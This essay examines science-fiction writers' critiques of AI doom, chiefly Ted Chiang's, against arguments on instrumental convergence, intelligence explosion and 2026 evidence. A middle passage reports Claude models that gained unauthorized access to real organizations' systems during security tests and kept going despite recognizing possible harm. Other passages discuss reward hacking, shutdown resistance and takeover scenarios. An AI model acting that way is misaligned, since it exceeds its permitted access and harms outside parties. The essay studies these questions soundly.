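# Science-fiction writers' critiques of AI doom: Ted Chiang, Cory Doctorow and others

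## What did Ted Chiang argue in 2017, and does the argument hold?

AI doom is the view that advanced artificial intelligence is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who hold it, often called doomers, usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The science-fiction writers Ted Chiang, Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, among others, reject this view and think the danger lies in the companies that build and use AI.

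Chiang wrote the best-known statement of this position. He is an American short-story writer who had by then won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, and Denis Villeneuve's film *Arrival* adapts his "Story of Your Life". BuzzFeed published his essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), on December 18, 2017, in a series on the forces that had shaped the year. The essay starts from remarks by Elon Musk, who had told a meeting of US governors that summer that AI threatened the existence of civilization. Musk had also given *Vanity Fair* the example of an AI assigned to pick strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to do the job better, and eventually works out that it could maximize its output by destroying civilization and covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Humanity dies as a side effect, without any malice on the AI's part.

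The example is a variant of the paperclip maximizer, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so its highest aim is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Preventing such mistakes is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI's goals and conduct match what people want.

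### The essay, step by step

Most people find the strawberry scenario absurd, but Chiang argues that many technologists do not because they already know companies that behave this way. The strawberry AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly, which he says every start-up would like to do. Facebook once had the motto "Move fast and break things". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also finds the AI's freedom from outside control familiar. When someone suggests that nobody would give a machine so much autonomy, doomers answer that the idea of an off switch does not apply. Chiang compares this attitude to the libertarianism of an industry that had long believed governments had no business regulating the internet.

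Chiang also argues that Silicon Valley imagined superintelligence as a ruthless capitalist, though the concept is so poorly defined that one could imagine it in almost any form "with equal justification". It might be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to follow.

Chiang thinks the imagined machine lacks insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done at some time. He says corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have it, but the market does not reward them for using it, and they learn from working in that market to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever sells.

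Chiang considers a more cynical explanation, that technology giants spread fear of AI to distract the public from their own business of selling data to advertisers. He rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from the distraction, was complacent about AI. Chiang concludes that the fears are probably sincere, and that Bill Gates and Musk assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves. Psychologists call this projection, attributing one's own traits to others without noticing it, though Chiang does not use the word. He ends by calling on companies to "wake up" and see the consequences of what they do, which he thinks they could manage without abandoning capitalism.

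Set out as premises and a conclusion, the part of the essay that concerns AI runs roughly like this:

1. Doomers picture a superintelligence that pursues one goal without limit and destroys whatever is in the way.
2. The idea of superintelligence gives this picture no more support than it gives to many harmless ones.
3. The picture closely resembles the conduct of technology companies, and prominent believers in it run such companies.
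4. So the believers' own habits best explain the belief, and the belief is no sign of a real threat.

Chiang's argument depends almost entirely on the claim about equal justification. If that claim is true, the fear is groundless whoever holds it, and the comparison with start-ups only explains how clever people came to make the mistake. But if it is false and there is some good reason to expect a ruthless superintelligence, Musk could still be right, even if he believed in the strawberry fields because they reminded him of himself.

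### Is a ruthless superintelligence any likelier than a gentle one?

Doomers do offer a reason, which they call instrumental convergence. This is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and its standard statement is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The strawberry picker is an example. Its only goal is to pick as many strawberries as possible. It has a reason to stay on, because it can't pick strawberries when switched off, and a reason to protect its goal, because there would be fewer strawberries if somebody changed it. It also has a reason to acquire land, water and energy, which would let it grow more strawberries, and to improve its own mind, which would make it better at farming.

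None of these steps depends on market share or the temperament of Californian founders. They also apply to other goals. A machine that proves theorems instead of picking strawberries still needs to stay on, and it can still use more computers and the matter to build them from. Chiang offers his mathematician as an obviously harmless alternative, but five years earlier Bostrom had used almost the same machine, one that only calculates the digits of pi, as an example of a dangerous one. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and humans are both a possible threat and a source of atoms. Even a small goal may not make a machine safe. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recount them forever, unless another of its goals made it stop.

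Chiang's genie is a different case. Doomers agree that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, and building one is the aim of alignment research, but they deny that one will be created without a great deal of work.

Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis. An agent that lacks easy ways of gathering resources, or that faces rivals of similar power, may gain too little from expansion to justify it. More recently, philosophers have attacked the thesis itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from "power would help this agent" to "this agent will pursue power". Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. For doom to follow, an AI must want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that it would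 accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Thorstad finds no good argument for this much stronger claim.

The usual argument is that engineers will fail to give AI the right goals. Thorstad accepts that they will fail to some degree, but an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and it would not be worth worrying about. The well-known laboratory failures come largely from simple systems with crude goals. One system, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Large language models, the text-trained AIs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much better at interpreting instructions. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every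 living human tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI will do ten hours into a difficult task. Thorstad's larger point holds without that evidence. Even if power would be useful to an AI, the claim that the AI would pursue it to the point of catastrophe needs a separate argument.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney models an agent that makes a series of choices leading to various outcomes, and represents ignorance of its goals by assigning values to those outcomes at random. On several definitions of power, such an agent will tend to favor choices that give it more power, so the thesis contains "at least an element of truth". But often we can't tell which of two options offers more power unless we know something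 about the agent's goals, and in those cases the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, such as the strawberry AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which addresses the narrower question of whether AIs will resist being turned off, is closer to Thorstad. It finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial additional assumptions to predict a catastrophe.

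None of this supports the claim of equal justification. The philosophers disagree about how strong the reasons are for expecting a power-seeking AI, but Chiang wrote as if there were none. His skepticism about doom holds up better than his argument for it. He complains that technologists cannot "conceive of moderation as a virtue". Applied to agents in general, this is close to Thorstad's bank example, since an agent with several values may stop long before it has planted every field. But Chiang was describing the characters of billionaires, and he never turned the remark into an argument about machines.

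### The replies of 2018

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Chiang within a month. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) praises Chiang's fiction and accepts the likeness between corporations and the imagined AI. He extends it to evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, and politics, which optimizes for electability, both regardless of what else humans value. (Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI", was making a similar comparison at the time.) The likeness has limits, since Bostrom had already pointed out in 2003 that corporations are too loosely integrated to count as single intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks. Alexander objects instead to the inference drawn from the likeness. A fusion power plant resembles a star and shares a mechanism with it, but it doesn't follow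 that stars are the real fusion plants or that engineers will never build another kind.

Alexander also distrusts the charge of projection because critics can make it against anyone. He parodies it by suggesting that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because he was himself a superstar whose fame drew money away from the humanities. In his clinical example, a patient says that her husband hates their children. A listener takes this as projection and decides that she is the one who hates them, when in fact the husband has been abusing them.

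The interpretation comes easily. In a later commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the writer discusses Musk's strawberry example and recalls a friend whose father had grown strawberries in Silicon Valley. The father lost his farm when the US government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the land became a parking lot. The writer concludes that our fears of AI are fears of ourselves. The story is sad and memorable, but it has no bearing on what a strawberry-picking AI would do.

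Alexander's best point is that the theory did not start in Silicon Valley. It came from Bostrom at Oxford and from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. This weakens the projection argument, which is about where the belief came from, because an Oxford philosopher has no start-up to project onto AI. Bostrom had even warned against projection in the 2012 paper, using Yudkowsky's example of old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien would share the artist's tastes. Chiang could reply that he was asking why the idea appealed to people like Musk and Gates. That is a reasonable question, but answering it does not show whether they are wrong.

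Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who admires Chiang, summarizes the essay in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018) as arguing that capitalism and superintelligence both optimize for something other than human well-being, but only capitalism exists, so only capitalism is dangerous. He calls the conclusion a non sequitur. He is right, but his summary is a little unfair to Chiang. The essay does observe that no robot could yet walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs, but it relies much more on the concept of superintelligence being vague than on superintelligence not existing.

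A reader called Sniffnoy commented that Alexander had not answered Chiang on the substance, which was whether an AI would behave as doomers fear. Another, Not A Random Name, found the post no more convincing than a bare assurance that Chiang was wrong. Alexander answered that he would respond to a substantive argument when Chiang made one, and linked to his *Superintelligence FAQ* for the technical case. Sniffnoy correctly replied that Chiang already had made one, in his sentence about equal justification. A third reader, petealexharris, thought that sentence was self-defeating, because if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to suppose that most of them are safe. His point shows that not knowing what form superintelligence will take is a poor reason to relax, though it doesn't prove that most forms are dangerous.

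Other commenters thought that Alexander had refuted something Chiang never said. The commenter komponisto argued that the essay is about capitalism and could hardly be an argument that AI is safe, since Chiang calls capitalism dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. Another, danielsodash, agreed, and ChuckleberryFinn added that Chiang was only ranking AI below a harm that already exists. Two others, adder and Mellow Irony, disagreed, quoting Chiang's remark that the sincerity of the doomers' fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat".

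Taken strictly, that sentence is true and modest, since a sincere fear can still be mistaken. But Chiang then says what the fears reflect instead, and elsewhere in the essay he writes, "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division". That is a claim about AI, and without equal justification it has very little support. Still, komponisto's reading does save the other half of the essay. If companies ignore the damage they do in pursuit of growth, they do so whatever superintelligence turns out to be like. Mellow Irony thought Chiang had weakened even this half by mocking the doomers, because if the two dangers are alike, people who fear one have a reason to fear the other.

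### Would a superintelligence have second thoughts?

Chiang's argument from insight does not depend on who believes in doom, so it needs a separate answer. He used to find it odd that the imagined machines could solve problems no human could, yet never asked whether their plan was a good idea. By his reasoning, an AI able to conquer the world should also be able to see that covering the Earth in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest.

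The difficulty is that, for the strawberry picker, a "good" idea is one that produces strawberries, and by that standard the plan is excellent. The underlying claim is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, the AI may understand that its makers would be horrified, but it has no goal that makes their horror matter. Sniffnoy compared it to people, who can learn that evolution shaped them to leave as many descendants as possible and feel no obligation to do so.

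Reflection might even make a machine more committed to its goal, because an agent considering a change to its highest goal will judge the change by the goal it has now, and by that measure the change looks bad. In 2003 Bostrom took this as a reason for hope, since an AI that started out friendly to humanity would want to stay that way. He also conceded that the reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and ideals and may have no highest goal. A language model trained on human writing may resemble humans in this respect. If it does, Chiang's hope that a machine would have second thoughts is less naive than it looks.

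Chiang's own example counts against his argument, however. He says that corporations act without insight even though the people in charge of them are capable of it. If a company made of human beings can do that, a machine could also have insight without acting on it.

By 2026 there was evidence from real systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) blames the models' recklessness in pursuit of the task and their biased reading of the evidence about where they were.

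The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly stated this in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the run from just before a harmful step, adding stronger signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. Anthropic concluded that awareness of possible harm was "insufficient to deter the behavior". Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably kept the model from taking that route.

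So an AI can recognize that it may be doing harm and continue anyway, which Chiang found hard to believe. The incidents are still far from the strawberry-field scenario. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. One model did look for money, because an intermediate step required it, but Thorstad never disputed that everyday kind of instrumental reasoning. Mythos 5 explained the facts away, as people do when they have already made up their minds, so it did not behave much like Bostrom's pi calculator, which would see the facts clearly and not care.

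Another model in the same group of incidents did what Chiang would want. After wrongly believing for a long time that it was working in a replica of the internet, it realized that its surroundings were real and stopped at once. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, since in most replays the model kept going. Chiang had written that people often get carried away in pursuit of a goal until a friend or a therapist points it out, and something similar was true of Mythos 5. The model stopped 90% of the time when the researchers inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before its next action, compared with 40% when the same reminder came three steps earlier.

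## Was Chiang right that computers will not make themselves smarter?

The strawberry picker becomes dangerous because it can redesign itself. Chiang disputed that step in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a March 2021 *New Yorker* essay. He argued against the intelligence explosion, a supposed runaway process in which each AI designs a better one.

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything else,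 as long as the machine told them how to control it.

### Chiang's case

Chiang compares this reasoning with an 11th-century proof of the existence of God. Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive, argued that a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't, and concluded that God exists. The usual objection is that nobody can define a thing into existence, and Chiang thinks Good tried to. The comparison is only partly fair, because Good argued about what would happen if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine and left open whether anybody will. But his definition does rely on the unstated assumption that a machine better than every human at designing machines could design one better than itself. It might not be able to if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

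The rest of the essay gives reasons to think that improvement is that hard. Believers often imagine that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise somebody to 350, who could then work out how to reach 400. Chiang points out that plenty of people have IQs of 130, and some have 160, but none of them has found a way to raise another person from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. This is a good argument about brains, but it is weaker for software, which engineers can copy, alter and test as often as they like. People make each new generation of AI models smarter than the last, which nobody can do for a person with an IQ of 70.

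His next example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose a programmer has an old compiler that runs slowly and produces slow programs. The programmer writes the code for a better one and translates it with the old compiler. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one translated it. The programmer then has the new compiler translate its own code, which produces a version that also runs fast, so a program has improved itself. But repeating the step only produces an identical copy, and any further progress has to come from a person with a new idea. The example proves less than Chiang wants, because a compiler only translates its code, while the AI in Good's argument would rewrite it.

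Some believers answer that engineers can make a system smarter without understanding it. Chiang takes this to mean that the system must have hidden "intelligence knobs" for them to turn, and he sees few candidates. One is faster hardware. But if a program is as capable as an average programmer, he says, running it a hundred times faster for a year is like locking an average programmer in a room for a century with a single task. He doubts that this would produce a superintelligence.

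Chiang accepts that one kind of self-improvement is real, but he says it happens in whole civilizations rather than in individuals. People invent tools for thinking, such as better ways of writing numbers, and later generations start out with them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, drew on the knowledge and labor of entire countries. By this reasoning, a single AI as intelligent as a person could no more start an intelligence explosion than a single person could.

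### How quickly do the gains shrink?

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first round adds 20% of the first AI's ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before: 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The total gain approaches 40% but never exceeds it. If each round adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. In an intermediate case, the additions shrink more slowly, with the second round adding half of the original 20%, the third a third of it, and the fourth a quarter.

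| Each later round adds | Total gain after 5 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as the one before | 39% | 40% | 40% |
| A half, a third, a quarter (and so on) of the first gain | 46% | 90% | None |
| As much as the first | 100% | 1,000% | None |

Chiang assumes that the gains from self-improvement eventually stop, and his compiler is an extreme example because it improves once and then stops. He thinks each improvement needs a new idea, and he doesn't see how a program on its own would keep producing them.

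Diminishing returns alone would not prove Chiang right. In the intermediate case, ability grows without limit even though each gain is smaller than the last, but it takes 83 rounds to double and more than 12,000 to triple. Growth without a limit does not guarantee an explosion. If every round took a year and added 20% of the starting ability, ability would rise in a straight line and people would have time to react. An explosion requires the gains to get bigger or the rounds to get faster.

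The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* objects that Chiang made the IQ ladder look harder to climb by spacing its rungs 50 points apart. Getting from 300 to 301 sounds possible, and fifty such steps lead to 350. This argument works only if the steps stay the same size. If each were half as long as the one before, IQ would never get past 302. The post has a better reply to Chiang's suspicion that intelligence must have some limit. It points out that the limit need not be anywhere near the human level. Even if Chiang is right about a limit, an AI that stopped improving at a thousand times human ability would still be alarming.

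The post also identifies computing power as a way to improve a model. People cannot attach a second brain to their own, but engineers can train a model on more computers, which for years had worked better than cleverer methods.

In *Until Its Time Comes*, the science-fiction editor and writer Jetse de Vries accepts most of Chiang's argument, including that civilizations can improve themselves, and does not expect a runaway intelligence explosion. He disputes the assumption that an AI would have to improve itself in isolation. Search engines and neural networks constantly take in what people write and do, and researchers and AI were already working together on improvements. AI is therefore part of a civilization that can improve itself. He adds that a visitor from a century ago, shown a smartphone that can reach almost all human knowledge, might think the explosion had already happened.

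This reply is the most damaging because it uses Chiang's best point against him. The programmer in the locked room is alone, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model, give them everything human scientists have published, and let them build on one another's results. De Vries himself thought in 2021 that computers lacked two things they would need, consciousness and a flexible command of language, but they soon acquired the second.

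The philosopher Catherine Stinson agrees with Chiang in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on his philosophy. She calls the intelligence explosion a slippery slope that would have to stay slippery all the way down. Even if an AI kept getting better at programming, she sees no reason why its social and practical skills would keep pace. It would need those skills to mine metals, maintain power grids and stop people from interfering. Her argument is stronger against a takeover of the world than against an explosion in AI research, because most of that research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers.

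### The evidence of late 2026

People on both sides often treat three separate claims as one: that AI helps to build AI, that the process can run without people, and that the gains compound without limit. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on all three, and it was mixed.

AI helps to build AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Such estimates are noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave one Claude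 model a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

A rising time horizon shows that models are improving, but not who or what is improving them. METR investigated this at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Still, even 1.3 times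 as fast is an acceleration, and Chiang's title is hard to defend if it means that computers cannot contribute to making computers smarter.

The process still needs people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still calls humans central to the work.

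Judgment seems to be harder for models than coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. These results give some support to Chiang's view that new ideas are the bottleneck.

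Ramez Naam, another science-fiction novelist, thinks the famous charts of AI progress exaggerate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test, so this is a serious correction to forecasts that AI will soon do years of work by itself. It does not show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's success rate had doubled in seven months.

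Nobody knows whether the gains will compound without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work has to produce more research overall, and more research has to produce better AI. The METR findings made him think the first link is much stronger than he had supposed. He is less sure about the second, because researchers need computers to run their experiments, and extra workers help little if they are all waiting for the same machines. A doubling of speed without such a bottleneck refutes the most pessimistic economists, but the bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way". He also warns that even without an explosion, full automation could make AI progress two or three times faster, which he doesn't think people could handle.

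In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that progress in algorithms has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high. More computing power is therefore not the only way to improve models, and AI agents can increasingly do the work of designing algorithms. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so Davidson's bottleneck remains plausible.

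The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress in AI than many people in the field do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. *The New Yorker* introduced Chiang's essay by predicting that the singularity, the point at which machines leave human intelligence behind, "will probably never come". Erdil's forecast is still much closer to Good's view than to Chiang's.

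### A blurry copy of the web

Chiang's doubts about language models are separate from his case against an explosion, but they favor the same conclusion. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (*The New Yorker*, February 2023), he compares a language model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. The model keeps the gist of what people have written online and fills the gaps with plausible guesses, which is why it makes things up. Chiang allows that the best way to compress many sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic. But GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, often failed at adding large numbers, so he concludes that it had not learned those rules.

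Two years later, Chiang went further in an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*. He said that language models reason no more than a telephone switchboard did, and that more data and processing power were bringing diminishing returns. He thought giving a model reliable tools would not help, because the unreliable program would still control them.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million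 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

This proof was not on the web, so nobody could have recovered it from a copy of the web, blurry or sharp. If finding it did not take reasoning, it is hard to see what Chiang means by "reasoning". His metaphor still fits a chatbot that gets a biography wrong, and it explains why checking the proof mattered so much. Chiang was right that a tool does not make the model using it reliable. But Lean rejects every faulty step, so an unreliable model can still produce a reliable proof. Such checking works in mathematics but much less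 well for the questions of judgment on which METR found models weak.

### Could an AI be dangerous without being conscious?

Chiang's most recent essay on AI, *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (Chiang, 2026), which *The Atlantic* published in June 2026, is about consciousness rather than self-improvement. It begins with how a language model works. Someone who asks a model to continue a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan gets lines for both, and nobody supposes that either man has come back to life. Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, summarizes Chiang's argument that a helpful chatbot is as fictional as the Caesar in that conversation, even though a person types the user's lines.

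Chiang therefore does not count a moving conversation as evidence of consciousness, just as no video, however sharp, would convince him that an astronaut was orbiting Alpha Centauri when nobody had yet landed on Mars. He would first want to see easier achievements, starting with a program that had a real or simulated body and could survive as well as a lizard, and continuing through the abilities of mice, wolves and chimpanzees. He thinks a body is necessary because desires and emotions require one.

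If Chiang is right that AI systems have no subjective experience, that matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but it doesn't make them safe. A chess program can beat grandmasters without feeling any wish to win. The strawberry picker needs only a way to rank outcomes and the ability to plan for the ones it ranks highest. The argument from instrumental convergence is about what such a system would do, so it works equally well if the system feels nothing. A machine doesn't even have to be intelligent to be dangerous. Stinson's example is a military drone built to shoot anything that walks like a human, which could commit genocide without understanding what a human is. Chiang comes close to admitting the general point when he writes that the lack of subjective experience "has little bearing" on whether language models are useful or change the economy.

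Part of the essay supports the doomers' case. Chiang argues that a conscience depends on feelings such as guilt, which a person acquires through a lifetime of hurting others and being hurt. He also argues that a language model can only rephrase the moral reasoning of people who have a conscience. In 2017 he had found it odd that a machine clever enough to take over the world would never ask whether it should. His later view would explain this, since a machine could become very capable without acquiring the feelings that restrain people.

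## What do Chiang, Doctorow and Stross think the danger is?

Chiang worries more about the companies that would own AI than about a machine without a conscience. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him whether people should fear superintelligent, self-replicating AI (Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Chiang replied that most fears of AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". Companies use new technology to raise profits and cut costs, and people fear losing their jobs to it.

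The blog kottke.org reprinted part of the interview under the title *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*. In it, Chiang imagines a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, childcare for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people there would worry much less about new technology and could judge it on its merits.

That is convincing about unemployment, but it doesn't answer Klein's question. Free childcare would not stop the strawberry-picking machine, and Danes would have as much reason to fear it as Americans. A society less driven by profit might take more care before building such a machine, but if such care is needed, people are right to fear the machine as well as capitalism.

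Chiang made a better argument in "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", a 2023 *New Yorker* essay that compares AI to the management consultancy. In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) quotes in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, Chiang imagines an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. This would solve much of the alignment problem, but companies could still use the AI to do as much harm as McKinsey does. Building an AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions would not help either, because most companies would buy a rival product that put shareholders first, just as they would hire McKinsey over a kinder consultancy.

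This argument shows that an AI can do what its owner wants and still harm everyone else, so obedience is not enough. Obedience may still be necessary, since an AI that its owner can't control could be dangerous even if the owner means well. The argument doesn't depend on anybody's psychology or on how vague the idea of superintelligence is.

### Stross's slow AI

The British novelist Charles Stross gave his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* at a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017, the same month Chiang's BuzzFeed essay appeared. He called corporations "very slow" AIs. Although he has written novels about the singularity, he told the audience that he did not expect one. He called Musk's alarm "mirror blind" because Musk's own companies were maximizers. That is close to Chiang's charge of projection, but Stross also makes a different point with the comparison between corporations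 and AIs.

He treats the history of companies as evidence about machines. In law a company is an artificial person. Until 1844, creating one in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament, and after that anybody could register one for a fee. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit goal of bringing in money, without which it goes bust or a rival takes it over. Usually it earns money by pursuing the overt goal, but it can also change its surroundings so that the money comes in anyway.

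Carmakers, for example, do better with more roads and suburbs, so they lobby for favorable laws. Stross thinks that carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together resemble a paperclip maximizer, one that kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect. Governments have partly brought it under control. Cars in the 1950s did not have seat belts as standard, and Stross credits regulation with making today's cars much safer.

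Stross expects regulation of AI to fail in two ways. Companies will capture the regulators, because most people who understand a complicated industry come from it. The rules will also arrive too late. By the time the European Union's rule on website cookies appeared in 2011, companies had other ways to track people. Uber had been running for eight years when the EU's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross thought the law would do even worse with real AI, which changes faster than companies do. Recent progress supports his forecast, since at the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, and few governments can write and pass a law that quickly.

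Chiang uses the likeness between companies and AI to explain why technologists fear a ruthless machine, and he concludes that the rest of us need not share that fear. Stross uses the likeness to predict what machines will do, so Alexander's comparison with stars does little to weaken his argument. An engineer building a fusion plant could learn a good deal from stars.

Stross blames many of the web's problems on the decision in the mid-1990s to pay for it with advertising, which rewards companies for holding people's attention, whether by pleasing or frightening them. Cory Doctorow, writing on the website Boing Boing (2017), praised Stross's talk but disagreed about the cause. He argued that if readers had paid a small sum for each page, companies would have found ways to extract more of those payments, because financial deregulation had made growth the highest corporate virtue.

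### Doctorow's reverse centaur

Doctorow's theory also starts with growth. Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, set it out in a lecture at the University of Washington in December 2025 and in a book the following June, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*. In the book, he says investors valued Amazon at $36 for every dollar it earned and the retailer Target at only $10, because they expected Amazon to keep growing. If they started to value Amazon like Target, it would lose about 72% of its value. Technology companies that already dominate their markets therefore need a new story about growth, he argues, and AI is the latest.

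The story is that AI will replace workers. Doctorow imagines a salesman telling a hospital chain to fire nine in ten of its radiologists. The chain would save $20 million a year and pay half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists would check the AI's diagnoses very quickly and take the blame for its mistakes.

Such a radiologist is a reverse centaur, a worker who serves a machine. An ordinary centaur is a person who is helped by a machine, such as someone driving a car or a radiologist who uses AI for a second opinion. Doctorow would welcome that second opinion, partly because he has cancer. But he thinks investors are paying for reverse centaurs, because a second opinion makes radiology more accurate without making it cheaper.

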